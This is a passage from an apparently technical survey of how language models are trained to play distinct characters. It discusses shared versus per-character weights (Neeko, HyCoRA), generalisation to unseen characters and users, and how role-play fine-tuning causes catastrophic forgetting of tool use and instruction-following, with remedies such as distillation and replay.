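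Again, the task may not have suited MiniMax-M2-her, which often acted out a scene instead of giving an introduction. In one, a man glances up from counting seedlings and remarks that after twenty years his wife is still waiting for proper answers too. This reveals few of his assigned attributes, but he seems more like a character than he would if the model had listed them. The study didn't test the model as it was before role-play training, so it can't show whether MiniMax's methods made characters more or less distinct.

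In HER, Du and colleagues addressed a narrower kind of sameness, in the order of thought, action and speech within a reply. In their training data, about 75% of replies had a thought, then an action, then speech. In one training run, a single order spread to 96% of replies, which would give every character the same rhythm. They rewrote the SFT data to mix many orders, and the most common one then made up only 49% of replies. Distinct-2 did not reveal the problem and was slightly higher in the collapsed run, at 0.433 compared with 0.426. But if every character uses the same mixture of orders, the gain is in variety within each character. To set characters apart, the mixture would have to differ between them, for example with one character speaking before thinking more often than another.

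### Choosing lines for the whole cast

In the TalkMatrix experiments of September 2026, Tsutsumi and Jinnai dealt with differences between characters directly, without further training. Their system for choosing board game lines compares what the characters say in the same situation:

$$C_D = \min_j \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<h} d\big(\phi(x_{i,j}),\, \phi(x_{h,j})\big)$$

Here *m* is the number of characters, and the other symbols are the same as in the formula for variety within a character, except that φ now represents style as well as content. Two characters who both admit defeat can therefore still count as different if they phrase it differently. The minimum comes from the situation where the characters are most alike, such as a defeat at which everyone says "You win".

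Tsutsumi and Jinnai removed each of the system's four criteria in turn and had a model judge score the resulting sets of lines out of 10:

| Criterion removed | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.44 |
| Variety within each character | 6.12 |
| Fit to the character | 6.12 |
| Fit to the situation | 5.76 |
| Difference between characters | 5.36 |

Without the comparison between characters, the system did no better than random choice, which scored 5.46. Another experiment also suggests that the comparison matters. The system scored 5.60 when it chose all the lines for one character before moving on to the next, and 6.32 when it chose the whole cast's lines for one situation at a time, which was nearly as high as the full search.

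The judge's instructions favour the full system here too, and with only 25 scenarios, the smaller gaps in the table could be chance. The formula also averages over pairs of characters, which can hide duplicates. A cast of six has 15 pairs, so two characters with identical lines barely lower the average if the other four are distinct. Taking the minimum over pairs as well would catch them.

Choosing lines one situation at a time would also suit a game that keeps growing. When the writers add an event, such as a flood at the landing stage, the system could choose lines for Hob, the bishop and everyone else together without changing their existing lines.

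## One model for many characters, including unseen ones

A game studio that wants to include Hob, his niece, the bishop and forty dockworkers can train a separate model for each character, or train one shared model and put the right profile in the prompt before each conversation. A compromise is to share most of the model but give each character a small set of added weights, which the program switches on when that character speaks.

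*Character-LLM* trained a separate model for each character, and small projects still do this. *HonkaiChat* (2025), for example, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to play characters from a video game, using 5,000 examples, half of them machine-generated. This took about two hours per character. RoleLLM, CoSER and Ditto each use one model for many characters. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), Ditto generates its own role-play dialogues for 4,000 characters and is then trained on them.

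### How one character's training affects another

In a shared model, training on Hob's lines changes weights that the model also uses to play the bishop. Let *L<sub>H</sub>* be the loss on one of Hob's records, *L<sub>B</sub>* the loss on one of the bishop's, and η the size of a training step. A small step on Hob's record changes the bishop's loss by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_H \cdot \nabla L_B$$

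where each gradient ∇*L* lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. If both records teach the model to stop offering help like an assistant, the gradients point in similar directions and the step helps both characters. But Hob's record may reward a full stop after "She ran, sir", while the bishop's rewards carrying on for another twenty words. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the step makes the bishop worse. This is interference.

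A profile in the prompt reduces the conflict, because the model can learn to write short sentences only when the profile calls for them. This helps only to the extent that the model learns to use the profile. The model is more likely to lose Hob's style when a developer trains it on Hob first and the bishop later, because the later training includes no records of Hob to counteract the changes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

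### Neeko's separate blocks

Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Neeko*, tried to prevent interference by giving each character its own part of a LoRA. With the original weights *W*<sub>0</sub> frozen as usual, Neeko divides *B* into *M* groups of *p* columns, one for each character, and *A* into *M* groups of *p* rows:

$$B = [\,B_1 \;\; B_2 \;\cdots\; B_M\,], \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ \vdots \\ A_M \end{bmatrix}, \qquad BA = \sum_{k=1}^{M} B_k A_k$$

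Character *k*'s block consists of *B<sub>k</sub>*, which is columns (*k* − 1)*p* + 1 to *kp* of *B*, and *A<sub>k</sub>*, which is the rows of *A* with the same numbers. Training on that character's dialogue updates only this block. With eight characters and *p* = 4, the whole LoRA has an inner dimension of 32, and each character's block holds 32,768 numbers in a layer with 4,096 rows and columns.

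The program also has to choose a block. It stores a vector *e<sub>k</sub>* for each character, computed from the profile. When a user asks for the evil wizard in Harry Potter without naming him, it turns the request into a vector and finds the most similar *e<sub>k</sub>*. A small gating network then computes one weight per block,

$$w_k = \operatorname{softmax}(W_G\, e_k)$$

and the program activates the block with the highest weight. Yu and colleagues report that the gate always chose correctly for characters in the training set.

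Neeko has two ways to add a new character *j*. Expansion trains a new block on the character's dialogue and freezes the old ones. Fusion needs no dialogue and blends the existing blocks, using the gate's weights for the new profile:

$$W_j = W_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_{jk}\, B_k A_k$$

The experiments used the scenes for *Character-LLM*'s nine figures. For the test of new characters, Yu and colleagues trained on eight and added the ninth later. GPT-3.5 scored the replies on seven criteria, which the table averages:

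| Method, with models of 7 billion parameters | Trained characters | New character | Memory | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama 2 chat | 5.35 | 5.53 | – | – |
| A full model per character | 5.62 | – | 107.84 GB | 48.55 h |
| One shared LoRA | 5.54 | 5.48 | 13.49 GB | 1.72 h |
| Neeko, with expansion | 5.61 | 5.62 | 13.55 GB | 2.01 h |

Neeko matched the separate models with an eighth of the memory. Its blocks can't interfere with each other, yet it led the shared LoRA by only 0.07 on trained characters, so interference probably did little harm in this experiment. It might do more harm with forty similar characters, such as dockworkers, than with a few famous figures as different as Beethoven and Voldemort.

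The new-character test scored only the ninth character, so it doesn't show whether the shared LoRA forgot the first eight, which is the problem that separate blocks are meant to solve. Fusion scored 5.57 on this test without any dialogue from the new character, but only 4.27 for how the character talks, compared with 4.83 for expansion. Fusion blends the blocks of existing characters, such as Beethoven and Cleopatra, so it is unlikely to reproduce a new character's verbal habits, like Hob's "sir".

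### Sharing half of the added weights

Separate blocks also prevent the model from using one character's dialogue to improve how it plays another. *HyCoRA* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore shares the *B* matrix between all characters and gives each one its own *A*. A small network generates each *A* from a vector for the character and another for the layer, so every character's dialogue helps to train that network. An additional loss pulls each character's vector towards representations of that character's replies and away from those of other characters' replies.

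Yang and colleagues compared the methods on the five Chinese roles in RoleBench, scoring replies by their word overlap with the reference replies. On general questions to the fourth role, separate LoRAs scored 49.8, Neeko 50.3 and HyCoRA 52.7. HyCoRA also led in most of the other comparisons. Yang and colleagues suggest that the separate modules had too little data. Separate LoRAs did better than HyCoRA, though, on questions about the fifth role's own life.

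Another experiment supports sharing some parameters between characters. When the network generated both matrices separately for each character, the score on general questions was 48.9, compared with 50.7 when the characters shared *B*. But an ordinary LoRA shared by all the characters did nearly as well as HyCoRA. With Qwen2-7B, the shared LoRA scored 50.6 and HyCoRA scored 51.2. The difference was larger with GPT-4 as judge, where HyCoRA had a win rate of 0.52, compared with 0.38 for the shared LoRA.

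HyCoRA identifies characters by number and doesn't use their profiles, so it has no weights for a character a user has just invented. CharLoRA, the method behind the Lu Xun chatbot, also combines shared and separate matrices, but its separate matrices are for different tasks instead of different characters.

### Training on one role or on all of them

*SHARP* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compared separate and joint training by testing whether a character treats friends and enemies differently. Other characters ask the main character to agree with simple claims, some true and some absurd, such as that all eggs are square. A loyal character might go along with an absurd claim from a friend and dispute a true one from an enemy.

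For each questioner *r*, let *S<sub>r</sub>* be the share of false claims that the character fails to reject, and *R<sub>r</sub>* the share of true claims that the character fails to accept. With *c<sub>r</sub>* equal to 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, the score for *n* questioners is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} c_r\,(S_r - R_r)$$

Kong and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models of three sizes, either on one role or on all roles together, and had them play Hermione. They used both full-parameter training and LoRA. The middle column gives their scores in percent:

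| Training | Score at 4B, 7B and 14B | Estimated gap between friends and enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter, one role | −2.4, −1.8, 6.7 | 20, 22, 10 |
| Full-parameter, all roles | −3.2, −3.3, 6.9 | 6, 3, 4 |
| LoRA, one role | 10.5, 9.0, 7.3 | 17, 26, 10 |
| LoRA, all roles | 11.0, 12.3, 10.2 | 19, 36, 16 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that separate full-parameter training helps a model keep relationships apart. Their results barely support this, since the separately trained models score about one point higher at the two smaller sizes and slightly lower at the largest.

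However, a flaw in the score hides part of the difference. In another of the paper's tests, three friends and two enemies questioned Harry. With that split, a model that disputes everything gets a negative score even if it treats everyone alike. The last column uses the published averages to estimate how much higher *S<sub>r</sub>* − *R<sub>r</sub>* was for friends than for enemies, assuming Hermione's questioners had the same split. On this estimate, separate full-parameter training distinguished friends from enemies better at every size.

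However, the separate 7B model failed to accept 76% of true claims, compared with 54% for the joint one, and took the wrong side about twice as often. With LoRA, joint training did better at all three sizes on both measures. These results concern one character and one kind of behaviour, but they suggest that full-parameter training on a single role can make a model too ready to disagree with anyone.

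### Why the amount of data per role matters

Yang and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both blame scarce data for the weaknesses of separate training. Suppose Hob would say "sir" in a quarter of his lines. In a sample of 20 lines, the word could easily appear in 15% to 35% of them, while in a sample of 1,600 the share would usually fall within about one point of 25%. A model trained only on the 20 lines learns chance patterns in that sample along with Hob's real habits. Adding the bishop's lines gives the model more evidence about conversation in general, but moves its estimate for "sir" towards a value that is wrong for both men.

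Training one model on several characters should therefore help most when each character has little data and the characters have much in common. Full-parameter training on a single character is especially risky because billions of weights can overfit a small sample. LoRA reduces the overfitting but doesn't make up for the lack of data.

### A small model with one fixed persona

Andreasen and Esterle (2026), in *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory*, took the separate-model approach for game characters that run on a player's own computer. They used LoRA to train a merchant's personality into a small model, so the prompt doesn't need to describe it. Two searchable stores supply the model with past conversations with the player and facts about the world. A game can use one innkeeper model for many innkeepers by swapping these stores. Each swap took less than 0.03 seconds.

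Starting from 10 to 20 handwritten exchanges, they trained an intermediate model that wrote more. After manual review they had about 115 exchanges, from which they produced a larger set of about 564. They trained three base models on each set and had a model judge check 100 replies for factual accuracy and proper refusals:

| Base model | Accuracy, smaller set | Accuracy, larger set |
|---|---|---|
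| DistilGPT-2 | 16% | 9% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 55% | 39% |

Mistral 7B did best, with 93% accuracy after training on the smaller set. It also did worse with the larger set, probably because the added dialogue for the same character was of lower quality, although overfitting is another possibility. The best model recalled details such as the player's name in all 30 test conversations and took 5.5 seconds per reply on an older graphics card.

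This shows that a fixed persona is practical, but Andreasen and Esterle didn't test whether it works better than a profile in the prompt. Storage is also an obstacle, because their Mistral version occupies 15.9 GB and forty complete copies would fill more than 600 GB. Sharing one model between many innkeepers solves that problem but gives them all the same voice and temperament.

### Characters the model has never seen

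A service that lets users invent characters can't train new weights for each one, so it needs a model that can read an unfamiliar profile and play the character it describes. CoSER's gains on books outside its training set suggest that some of this skill carries over, though many of those books were famous.

*OpenCharacter* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to teach a model to play unseen characters by training it on about 20,000 others. GPT-4o expanded a one-line description of each into a profile with a name, age, appearance, history and personality. The researchers then assigned three random characters to each of 102,084 instructions, which gave about 306,000 replies. The model has little chance to memorise any character, because it sees only around 15 replies for each, compared with 1,600 scenes per character in *Character-LLM*.

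They produced the replies in two ways. In rewriting, a language model puts an existing answer into the character's voice. In generation, it writes a new answer from only the profile and the question. Llama 3 70B wrote both sets of replies, using the same questions. A Llama 3 8B assistant scored 4.62 out of 5 without character training. Training on the rewritten replies lowered its score to 4.37, while training on the generated ones raised it to 4.66.

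Wang and colleagues blame the quality of the old answers. Rewriting also keeps content written without the character in mind. If the original answer explains tides with gravity and orbits, Hob's rewritten answer gives the same explanation with "sir" at the end, while a new answer written for him might be about when he can land the ferry.

The final model trained on generated replies. PersonaGym, a benchmark with 200 personas and 10,000 questions, gave these results, with GPT-4o as judge:

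| Criterion | Llama 3 8B, untuned | OpenCharacter 8B | Llama 3 70B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected action | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.59 |
| Toxicity control | 4.58 | 4.78 | 4.59 |
| Linguistic habits | 4.05 | 4.27 | 4.33 |
| Persona consistency | 4.54 | 4.51 | 4.72 |
| Action justification | 4.57 | 4.58 | 4.64 |
| Average | 4.45 | 4.52 | 4.58 |

The 8B model's average score is level with GPT-4o's, which ranged from 4.48 to 4.53 depending on the version. But nearly all of the 8B model's gain came from less toxic language and a more distinctive way of speaking, and its persona consistency didn't improve. PersonaGym supplies only a short persona, so it doesn't test whether the model can use the long profiles it trained with.

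The model probably learned much of its style from whichever model wrote its training replies. On a shorter version of the benchmark, training on Llama 3 70B's replies to one set of instructions raised the 8B model's score for linguistic habits from 4.05 to 4.31, while training on GPT-4o's replies to the same instructions lowered it to 3.89. Llama 3 70B itself scored 4.38 and GPT-4o 3.69, so in both cases the 8B model's score moved towards that of the model that wrote the replies.

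### Unfamiliar conversation partners

Who a character is talking to can also make them hard to play. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on film dialogue and then varied who each character talked to. Harry from *When Harry Met Sally* might talk to Sally or to Superman. A judge read the conversation and tried to pick the speaker's biography from three similar ones, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

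| Conversation | Fine-tuned | Untuned |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 70.3% | 81.6% |
| Unfamiliar partner | 49.6% | 69.6% |
| Familiar topic | 56.6% | 73.7% |
| Unfamiliar topic | 56.1% | 73.5% |

The topic barely affected recognition, but an unfamiliar partner lowered it by 21 points after fine-tuning and by 12 before. People judging the fine-tuned model's conversations also did worse with unfamiliar partners, at 37.3% correct compared with 49.7% for familiar ones. "Familiar" pairs included two newly invented people talking to each other, so the drop may come from mixing characters from different worlds rather than from novelty itself.

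Some of the drop may come from the judge, which also saw the partner's biography in half of the tests. Sally's biography is a strong clue that the other speaker is Harry, while Superman's doesn't help identify who is speaking with him.

The untuned model often copied from the prompt, so its higher scores don't mean that it played the characters better. Its dialogue contained 40.7% of the rare words in the biographies, compared with 5.2% for the fine-tuned model and 5.8% for the real film dialogue. If Hob says that he is a ferryman on a tidal river, the judge can easily identify him. The fine-tuned model hinted at its characters more as a screenwriter would, which is better dialogue but gives the judge less evidence.

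For a chatbot, every user is a potential Superman. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* also found that a change of user was a greater risk than a change of character. Its models learned from English-language user descriptions and real-world characters. The test then introduced users from five other language backgrounds, fictional characters, or longer and reworded conversations. The paper derives an upper limit on how much performance can fall:

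$$\text{drop} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\,\hat{H} \sum_{z} \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_z \,\|\, Q_z)} + 8\Delta^{1/4}$$

The sum runs over users, characters and dialogues. *D*<sub>JS</sub> is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the training distribution *P<sub>z</sub>* and the test distribution *Q<sub>z</sub>* are the same. *Ĥ* measures uncertainty about replies, and Δ measures how far the model's replies differ from the references. The limit is loose, but it shows how the risks add up when both the user and the character are new. In the experiments, the estimated limit was highest for users with a Chinese background.

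Adding about 3,000 machine-written dialogues to the original 5,000 brought no stable improvement. Reinforcement learning after SFT helped more consistently.

### More characters or more dialogue for each?

More good dialogue per character should help a model that plays a fixed cast, because it has to learn those characters' particular habits and memories. Training on a larger cast has a clearer theoretical advantage when users invent the characters, because a model that sees thousands of characters a few times each can't rely on memorizing them and should learn to use the profile more.

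The evidence for that advantage is thin. Wang and colleagues say that a large, diverse cast helped, but they never vary the number of characters in their published comparisons. They do include a rough test of more dialogue per character, training one version of their model on about 8 replies per character and the final version on about 15, with the same 20,000 characters. On the full PersonaGym benchmark, the average rose from 4.50 to 4.52 when training started from the Llama assistant, and fell from 4.48 to 4.46 when it started from the plain base model. Nearly doubling the dialogue made no visible difference, though the comparison isn't clean because the extra replies answered a different and harder set of instructions.

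The SHARP experiment can't settle the question either, because its joint models were trained on both more characters and more dialogue in total. A direct test would fix the total at, say, 160,000 replies and divide them among 100, 1,000 or 10,000 characters, with the same writer and the same kinds of question. It would then score each model on training characters and newly invented ones, in conversations with users unlike those in the corpus.

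## What character training costs in general ability

A game studio may also want the model that plays Hob Tarrant to look up tide times, charge fares and follow formatting rules. Training on character dialogue can damage these abilities. The damage ranges from slight to severe, depending heavily on what other data the training includes.

### Why a narrow corpus damages other abilities

Catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's general abilities as well as its characters. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) lists weaker reasoning and safety among the effects on language models, and cites descriptions of the problem from as early as 1989.

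A training step on one of Hob's records can raise the loss on a correct tool call, just as it can raise the loss on the bishop's records. If the bishop's records are in the corpus, training on them counteracts changes that make the model worse at playing him. If the corpus has no tool calls, nothing in training counteracts the damage to tool calling. The model can lose that ability completely without any rise in the training loss, so a developer who watches only the loss won't notice.

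Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, examined which abilities suffer. They fine-tuned three small assistants on 9,600 short questions and answers about new facts, taken either from technical documents or from biomedical articles. These are the average results:

| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Typical answer before (words) | Typical answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
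| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | −0.4 | – | – |

Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, so it was the only test in which the models didn't have to write anything. The models seem to have kept most of their knowledge but stopped answering like assistants. When asked to write a friend a letter, all in lowercase, urging them to vote, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. On the reasoning test, the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't read rose from 6% to 45%.

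The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. Shi and colleagues taught facts rather than characters, but many character corpora also consist of short replies. A model trained to answer everything in eleven words, as Hob does, could plausibly fail the same tests for the same reason.

### The characters in KuaiRP

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* tracks this kind of forgetting through every stage of a role-play model's training. Kuaishou wanted a small model that could play characters from one novel's world, recall facts about that world without looking them up, and call the functions that trigger game events.

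The developers took 12 characters from the novel and invented 13 more to balance ages, genders and personalities. Each character had one profile for male players and another for female players. Qwen2.5-14B simulated the users, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet simulated the characters. At first every conversation had 15 turns, but the trained model did much worse after about the tenth turn, so the developers switched to a mixture of lengths. Hidden instructions made the simulated users ask about the history of the world, try to make the character break role, or prompt a tool call, so the corpus included some tool use.

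They first tried LoRA on Qwen3-8B. The model easily learned the dialogue format and was less prone to overfitting, but it learned little about the novel's world. At a higher learning rate, it learned more facts but overfit. They therefore trained all the parameters, although this exposes more of the model to forgetting. Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off. Compared with full training, LoRA reduced the average loss across their five general tests from 28.1 points to 13.7, but it also reduced the gain on new facts from 15.2 points to 5.1.

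### One tool call, whatever the request

To measure tool use, the Kuaishou developers used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The model reads a request and a list of functions, then has to write the right calls. The table gives the main results for Qwen3-8B, in percent except for the last row:

| Test | Original model | After SFT | After the full process |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function offered, one call needed | 75.8 | 71.9 | 74.8 |
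| Several functions offered, one call needed | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| One function offered, several calls needed | 93.0 | 0.5 | 93.5 |
| Several functions offered, several calls needed | 89.0 | 0.5 | 83.5 |
| No suitable function offered, no call needed | 79.7 | 9.0 | 81.6 |
| Overall score | 24.83 | 12.53 | 24.78 |

After SFT, the model seems to have made exactly one function call whenever it was given a list of functions. Suppose Hob's model has a function that looks up the tide on a given day. It would correctly make one call when a player asks about tonight's tide. But it would also make only one call when a player asks about tonight and tomorrow, which takes two, and it would look up the tide even when a player asks how Hob's brother is doing, which takes none. The model may have learned to do this from the training conversations, for example if their tool calls always came one at a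 time.

On this reading, the model could still choose a function and fill in its details but no longer adapted the number of calls to the request. Shi and colleagues' models changed similarly, losing much more of their usual manner of answering than of their knowledge.

The overall score is a weighted sum. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, 40% of the weight goes to agentic tasks such as web search, 30% to conversations of several turns, and 10% to each of three simpler parts. Those three parts alone add up to KuaiRP's published overall score at every stage:

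$$0.1 \times (88.33 + 80.24 + 79.69) = 24.83 \quad\text{before SFT}$$

$$0.1 \times (41.85 + 74.54 + 8.96) = 12.53 \quad\text{after SFT}$$

The agentic and multi-turn parts therefore added nothing to the score, either because the developers skipped them or because every version scored zero. Without them, the highest possible score is 30, so the original model's 24.83 is a much better result than it looks. More than half of the fall came from unnecessary calls, and most of the rest from requests that need several calls. However, the results cover only single requests, so they don't show whether training damaged the model's ability to carry out tasks with many steps, or whether the later stages recovered it.

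### Reinforcement learning with three rules

SFT left other faults too. Besides the growing length and copied lines mentioned earlier, the model sometimes broke the rules for marking actions. A program can check for all of these, so the developers turned them into a reward for reinforcement learning:

$$r = \min(r_{\text{format}},\ r_{\text{length}},\ r_{\text{diversity}})$$

Each part of the reward is either 1 or 0. The format part is 1 if the reply marks actions correctly, and the length part is 1 if the reply contains between 1 and 100 characters of speech. The diversity part is 1 if no sentence overlaps with an earlier one by more than 0.4, using the comparison of neighbouring characters described earlier. The reward is the minimum of the three, so it is 1 only if the reply passes every check. If it were the average, Hob could repeat his last reply word for word and still score two thirds.

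The next table shows Qwen3-8B's scores at each stage of the process. "Own world" means characters from the novel's setting, and "knowledge" is the share of questions about that setting that the model answered correctly. The diversity and length scores come from general role-play.

| Stage | Tool use | Consistency, general | Consistency, own world | Diversity | Length | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
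| Original model | 24.83 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 80.9 | 97.8 | 1.9 |
| SFT | 12.53 | 86.2 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 | 38.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.55 | 86.0 | 90.6 | 94.9 | 98.5 | 34.3 |
| Distillation, stage 1 | 24.83 | 86.6 | 90.1 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 9.5 |
| Distillation, stage 2 | 24.76 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 32.9 |
| Stage 2 with weighting | 24.78 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 95.2 | 98.7 | 32.9 |

Reinforcement learning fixed the length of replies and raised the diversity score, but tool use stayed as poor as before. Nothing in the reward concerned tools, so the training didn't reteach the model to use them. The reward didn't measure fidelity to the character either, and consistency hardly changed.

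### Going back to the original model

The developers used the damaged model as a teacher rather than repairing it. The student was the original Qwen3-8B, which could still call tools. They used two stages of on-policy distillation to try to pass on the role-play ability without the forgetting.

In stage 1, the student writes a reply and receives a reward for each token *y<sub>t</sub>*:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid s_t)$$

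Here π<sub>T</sub> and π<sub>S</sub> are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and *s<sub>t</sub>* is everything before the token. Suppose the student, playing Hob, starts its answer to the customs officer with "Certainly". If the word's probability is 0.5 under the student and 0.01 under the teacher, the reward is −3.9, and training makes the word less likely. If the next word has the same probability under both, the reward is zero and the word has almost no effect on training. Training therefore changes the student mainly where it speaks out of character.

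The tool-use score was unchanged after stage 1, at 24.83, and the role-play scores stayed close to the teacher's. But the student scored only 9.5% on knowledge of the novel's world, compared with the teacher's 34.3%. The method can reward only what the student writes. If the novel gives Hob's river an invented name, the original Qwen will almost never produce that name, so there is almost never a chance to reward it.

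Stage 2 solves this by comparing the two models on the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, whether or not the student chose any of them:

$$L(s_t) = \sum_{v \in \text{top 64}} \pi_T(v \mid s_t)\left[\log \pi_T(v \mid s_t) - \log \pi_S(v \mid s_t)\right]$$

If the teacher gives the river's name a high probability, the loss is large until the student does too. This pushes the student harder, but the developers found that it caused overfitting and weakened role-play, so they used it only on conversations about the novel's world. The knowledge score rose to 32.9%, and the tool-use score barely changed.

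They also added a weighting to handle replies that go wrong early. Once the student has written something the teacher would never say, the teacher's advice about the next word becomes less reliable. The method adds up the divergence between the models over the earlier tokens and multiplies the loss at token *t* by

$$w_t = \max\left(0.05,\ e^{-0.1 \times \text{accumulated divergence}}\right)$$

before rescaling the weights. An accumulated divergence of 10 cuts the weight to 0.37, and at about 30 it reaches the minimum.

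The benefit of this weighting is uncertain. The developers say it helped the model learn the novel's world more thoroughly, but the 8B model scored 32.9% both with and without it. The 4B model improved from 17.1% to 20.0%. The weighting also raised the 8B model's consistency on characters from the novel's world by 2.1 points, about as much as the score varied between runs.

The recovery of tool use is much clearer, but its cause is uncertain. The student learned from its own replies, but it also trained at a learning rate of one millionth, a tenth of the rate for SFT. Smaller steps do less damage to other abilities, so the lower rate may explain some of the recovery. The developers could have separated the two causes by running ordinary SFT at the lower rate. The published tool-use scores also cover only the 8B model.

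### What Kuaishou gained

On general characters, the finished 8B model scored less than one point higher for consistency than the original model given only a prompt with a length limit. The smaller model's consistency score rose more, from 75.3 to 83.2, but its score for remembering facts from earlier in the conversation fell from 80.5 to 71.4.

The training was more useful for the novel's world. Consistency rose by seven points for the 8B model, well beyond the variation between runs, and the model learned facts that the original couldn't have contained. The developers wanted those facts inside the model, so they didn't report how the original would do with retrieval. A studio that can use retrieval might get much of the benefit without the forgetting. The trained model also refused risky requests more often, which a prompt or a separate filter might not achieve as reliably.

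When the developers repeated the process with a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, they couldn't get stable improvements. They thought this was because the model was already highly consistent and their training data hadn't kept up with it. A stronger starting model has less to gain from the same data, but training can still make it forget existing abilities.

### A benchmark that resembles the reward

KuaiRP's diversity score rose from 85.2 to 94.9 during reinforcement learning, but the benchmark is nearly identical to the training reward. Both compare sentences the same way, ignore those with fewer than five characters, and give full marks up to an overlap of 0.4. The main difference is that above 0.4 the reward drops straight to zero, while the benchmark score falls gradually.

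Any reply that earns the diversity reward in Chinese will therefore get the full score on the benchmark, if the earlier conversation is the same. The increase shows that reinforcement learning worked as intended and that the model now repeats fewer sentences. It is weak evidence that the model's conversation is more varied in other ways, because a reworded repetition passes both checks.

The length scores have a similar problem. The reward allows up to 100 characters of speech and the benchmark allows replies of 15 to 150 Chinese characters, so a model that learns the reward's limit will usually meet the benchmark's too. The consistency scores are more independent because the reward doesn't use them, and they changed least.

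A better test of diversity would use a measure that isn't part of the reward, such as Self-BLEU on repeated answers to the same question. Players could also say whether a long conversation feels repetitive. The developers acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure how interesting the characters are.

### Mixing in general data

A simpler way to limit forgetting is replay, or mixing examples of the old abilities into the new training data. Each batch then includes examples that correct the model if it starts to lose its ability to reason or follow instructions. Developers of role-play models often do this. Half of CoSER's training data, for example, was ordinary assistant data.

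Shi and colleagues tested what the model should rehearse. Before training, the original model answered 9,600 general instructions on subjects such as mathematics, code and translation. During training, they combined the ordinary loss on the new facts, *L<sub>D</sub>*, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model on those saved answers:

$$L = L_D + 0.25\; \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)\right]$$

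Here *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>θ</sub> are the original and current models' probabilities for the next token. They also applied the same penalty to other texts, with these average results:

| Text on which the model had to stay close to the original | Gain on new facts | Average loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| The new factual answers | 14.0 | 20.6 |
| Text that the original model wrote without any instruction | 15.6 | 9.2 |
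| The original model's answers to general instructions | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Rehearsing answers to real instructions removed most of the forgetting, and the model still learned the new facts. The model's own answers worked better than answers from an existing dataset. When Shi and colleagues trained on the sampled words instead of the full probabilities, scores fell by an average of 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's. The dataset's answers protect general ability too, but they also teach the model a new way of answering.

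*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, reports similar results. Mixing several styles of training answer did little to prevent forgetting. Answers sampled from a model trained with reinforcement learning worked far better, even though they all followed one fixed format. The paper attributes this to the answers matching the original model's distribution more closely. A character corpus with many different voices may therefore help keep Hob and the bishop distinct, but it won't necessarily preserve the model's mathematical ability.

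There is less evidence from role-play itself. To limit forgetting, *RoleMRC* uses an SFT mixture of 80,000 examples: 24,000 from its own corpus, 16,000 from RoleBench and 40,000 general instructions. It reports better instruction-following with no loss of general role-play or reasoning. However, it starts from base models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Such models have fewer assistant habits to lose, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of training a finished assistant.

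*Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2025) also reports that its training method preserved general knowledge. But tests of knowledge can miss the kind of damage that Shi and colleagues found, because a model can still choose the right answer on MMLU after it has stopped writing usable solutions to problems.

*PsyMem* rewrites general data so that it looks like role-play. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA in two stages, using dialogue from 539 novels. In stage 1, the models learned to play characters from profiles with 26 psychological ratings. In stage 2, they learned to use retrieved memories as well, together with a set of ordinary conversations. A language model had given each speaker in those conversations a personality and a scene. The loss for stage 2 was

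$$L = 20\,L_{\text{role-play}} + L_{\text{general}}$$

so the role-play loss counted twenty times as much as the general loss. A model judge scored the resulting dialogues for coherence:

| Starting model | Before training | With plain general data | With rewritten general data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.0 | 82.2 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.4 | 93.4 | 96.2 |

The rewritten data also gave better character fidelity, at 82.6 compared with 81.6 for Qwen. Fidelity was lower with 3,000 rewritten samples than with 1,500, possibly because machine-written text began to dominate.

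PsyMem treats the loss of coherence as catastrophic forgetting, but it measures coherence in conversations between characters and reports no separate tests of mathematics, coding or tool use. The results show that rewritten data makes a role-playing model more coherent, but not how well it preserves the model's other abilities.

### The cost of playing a role

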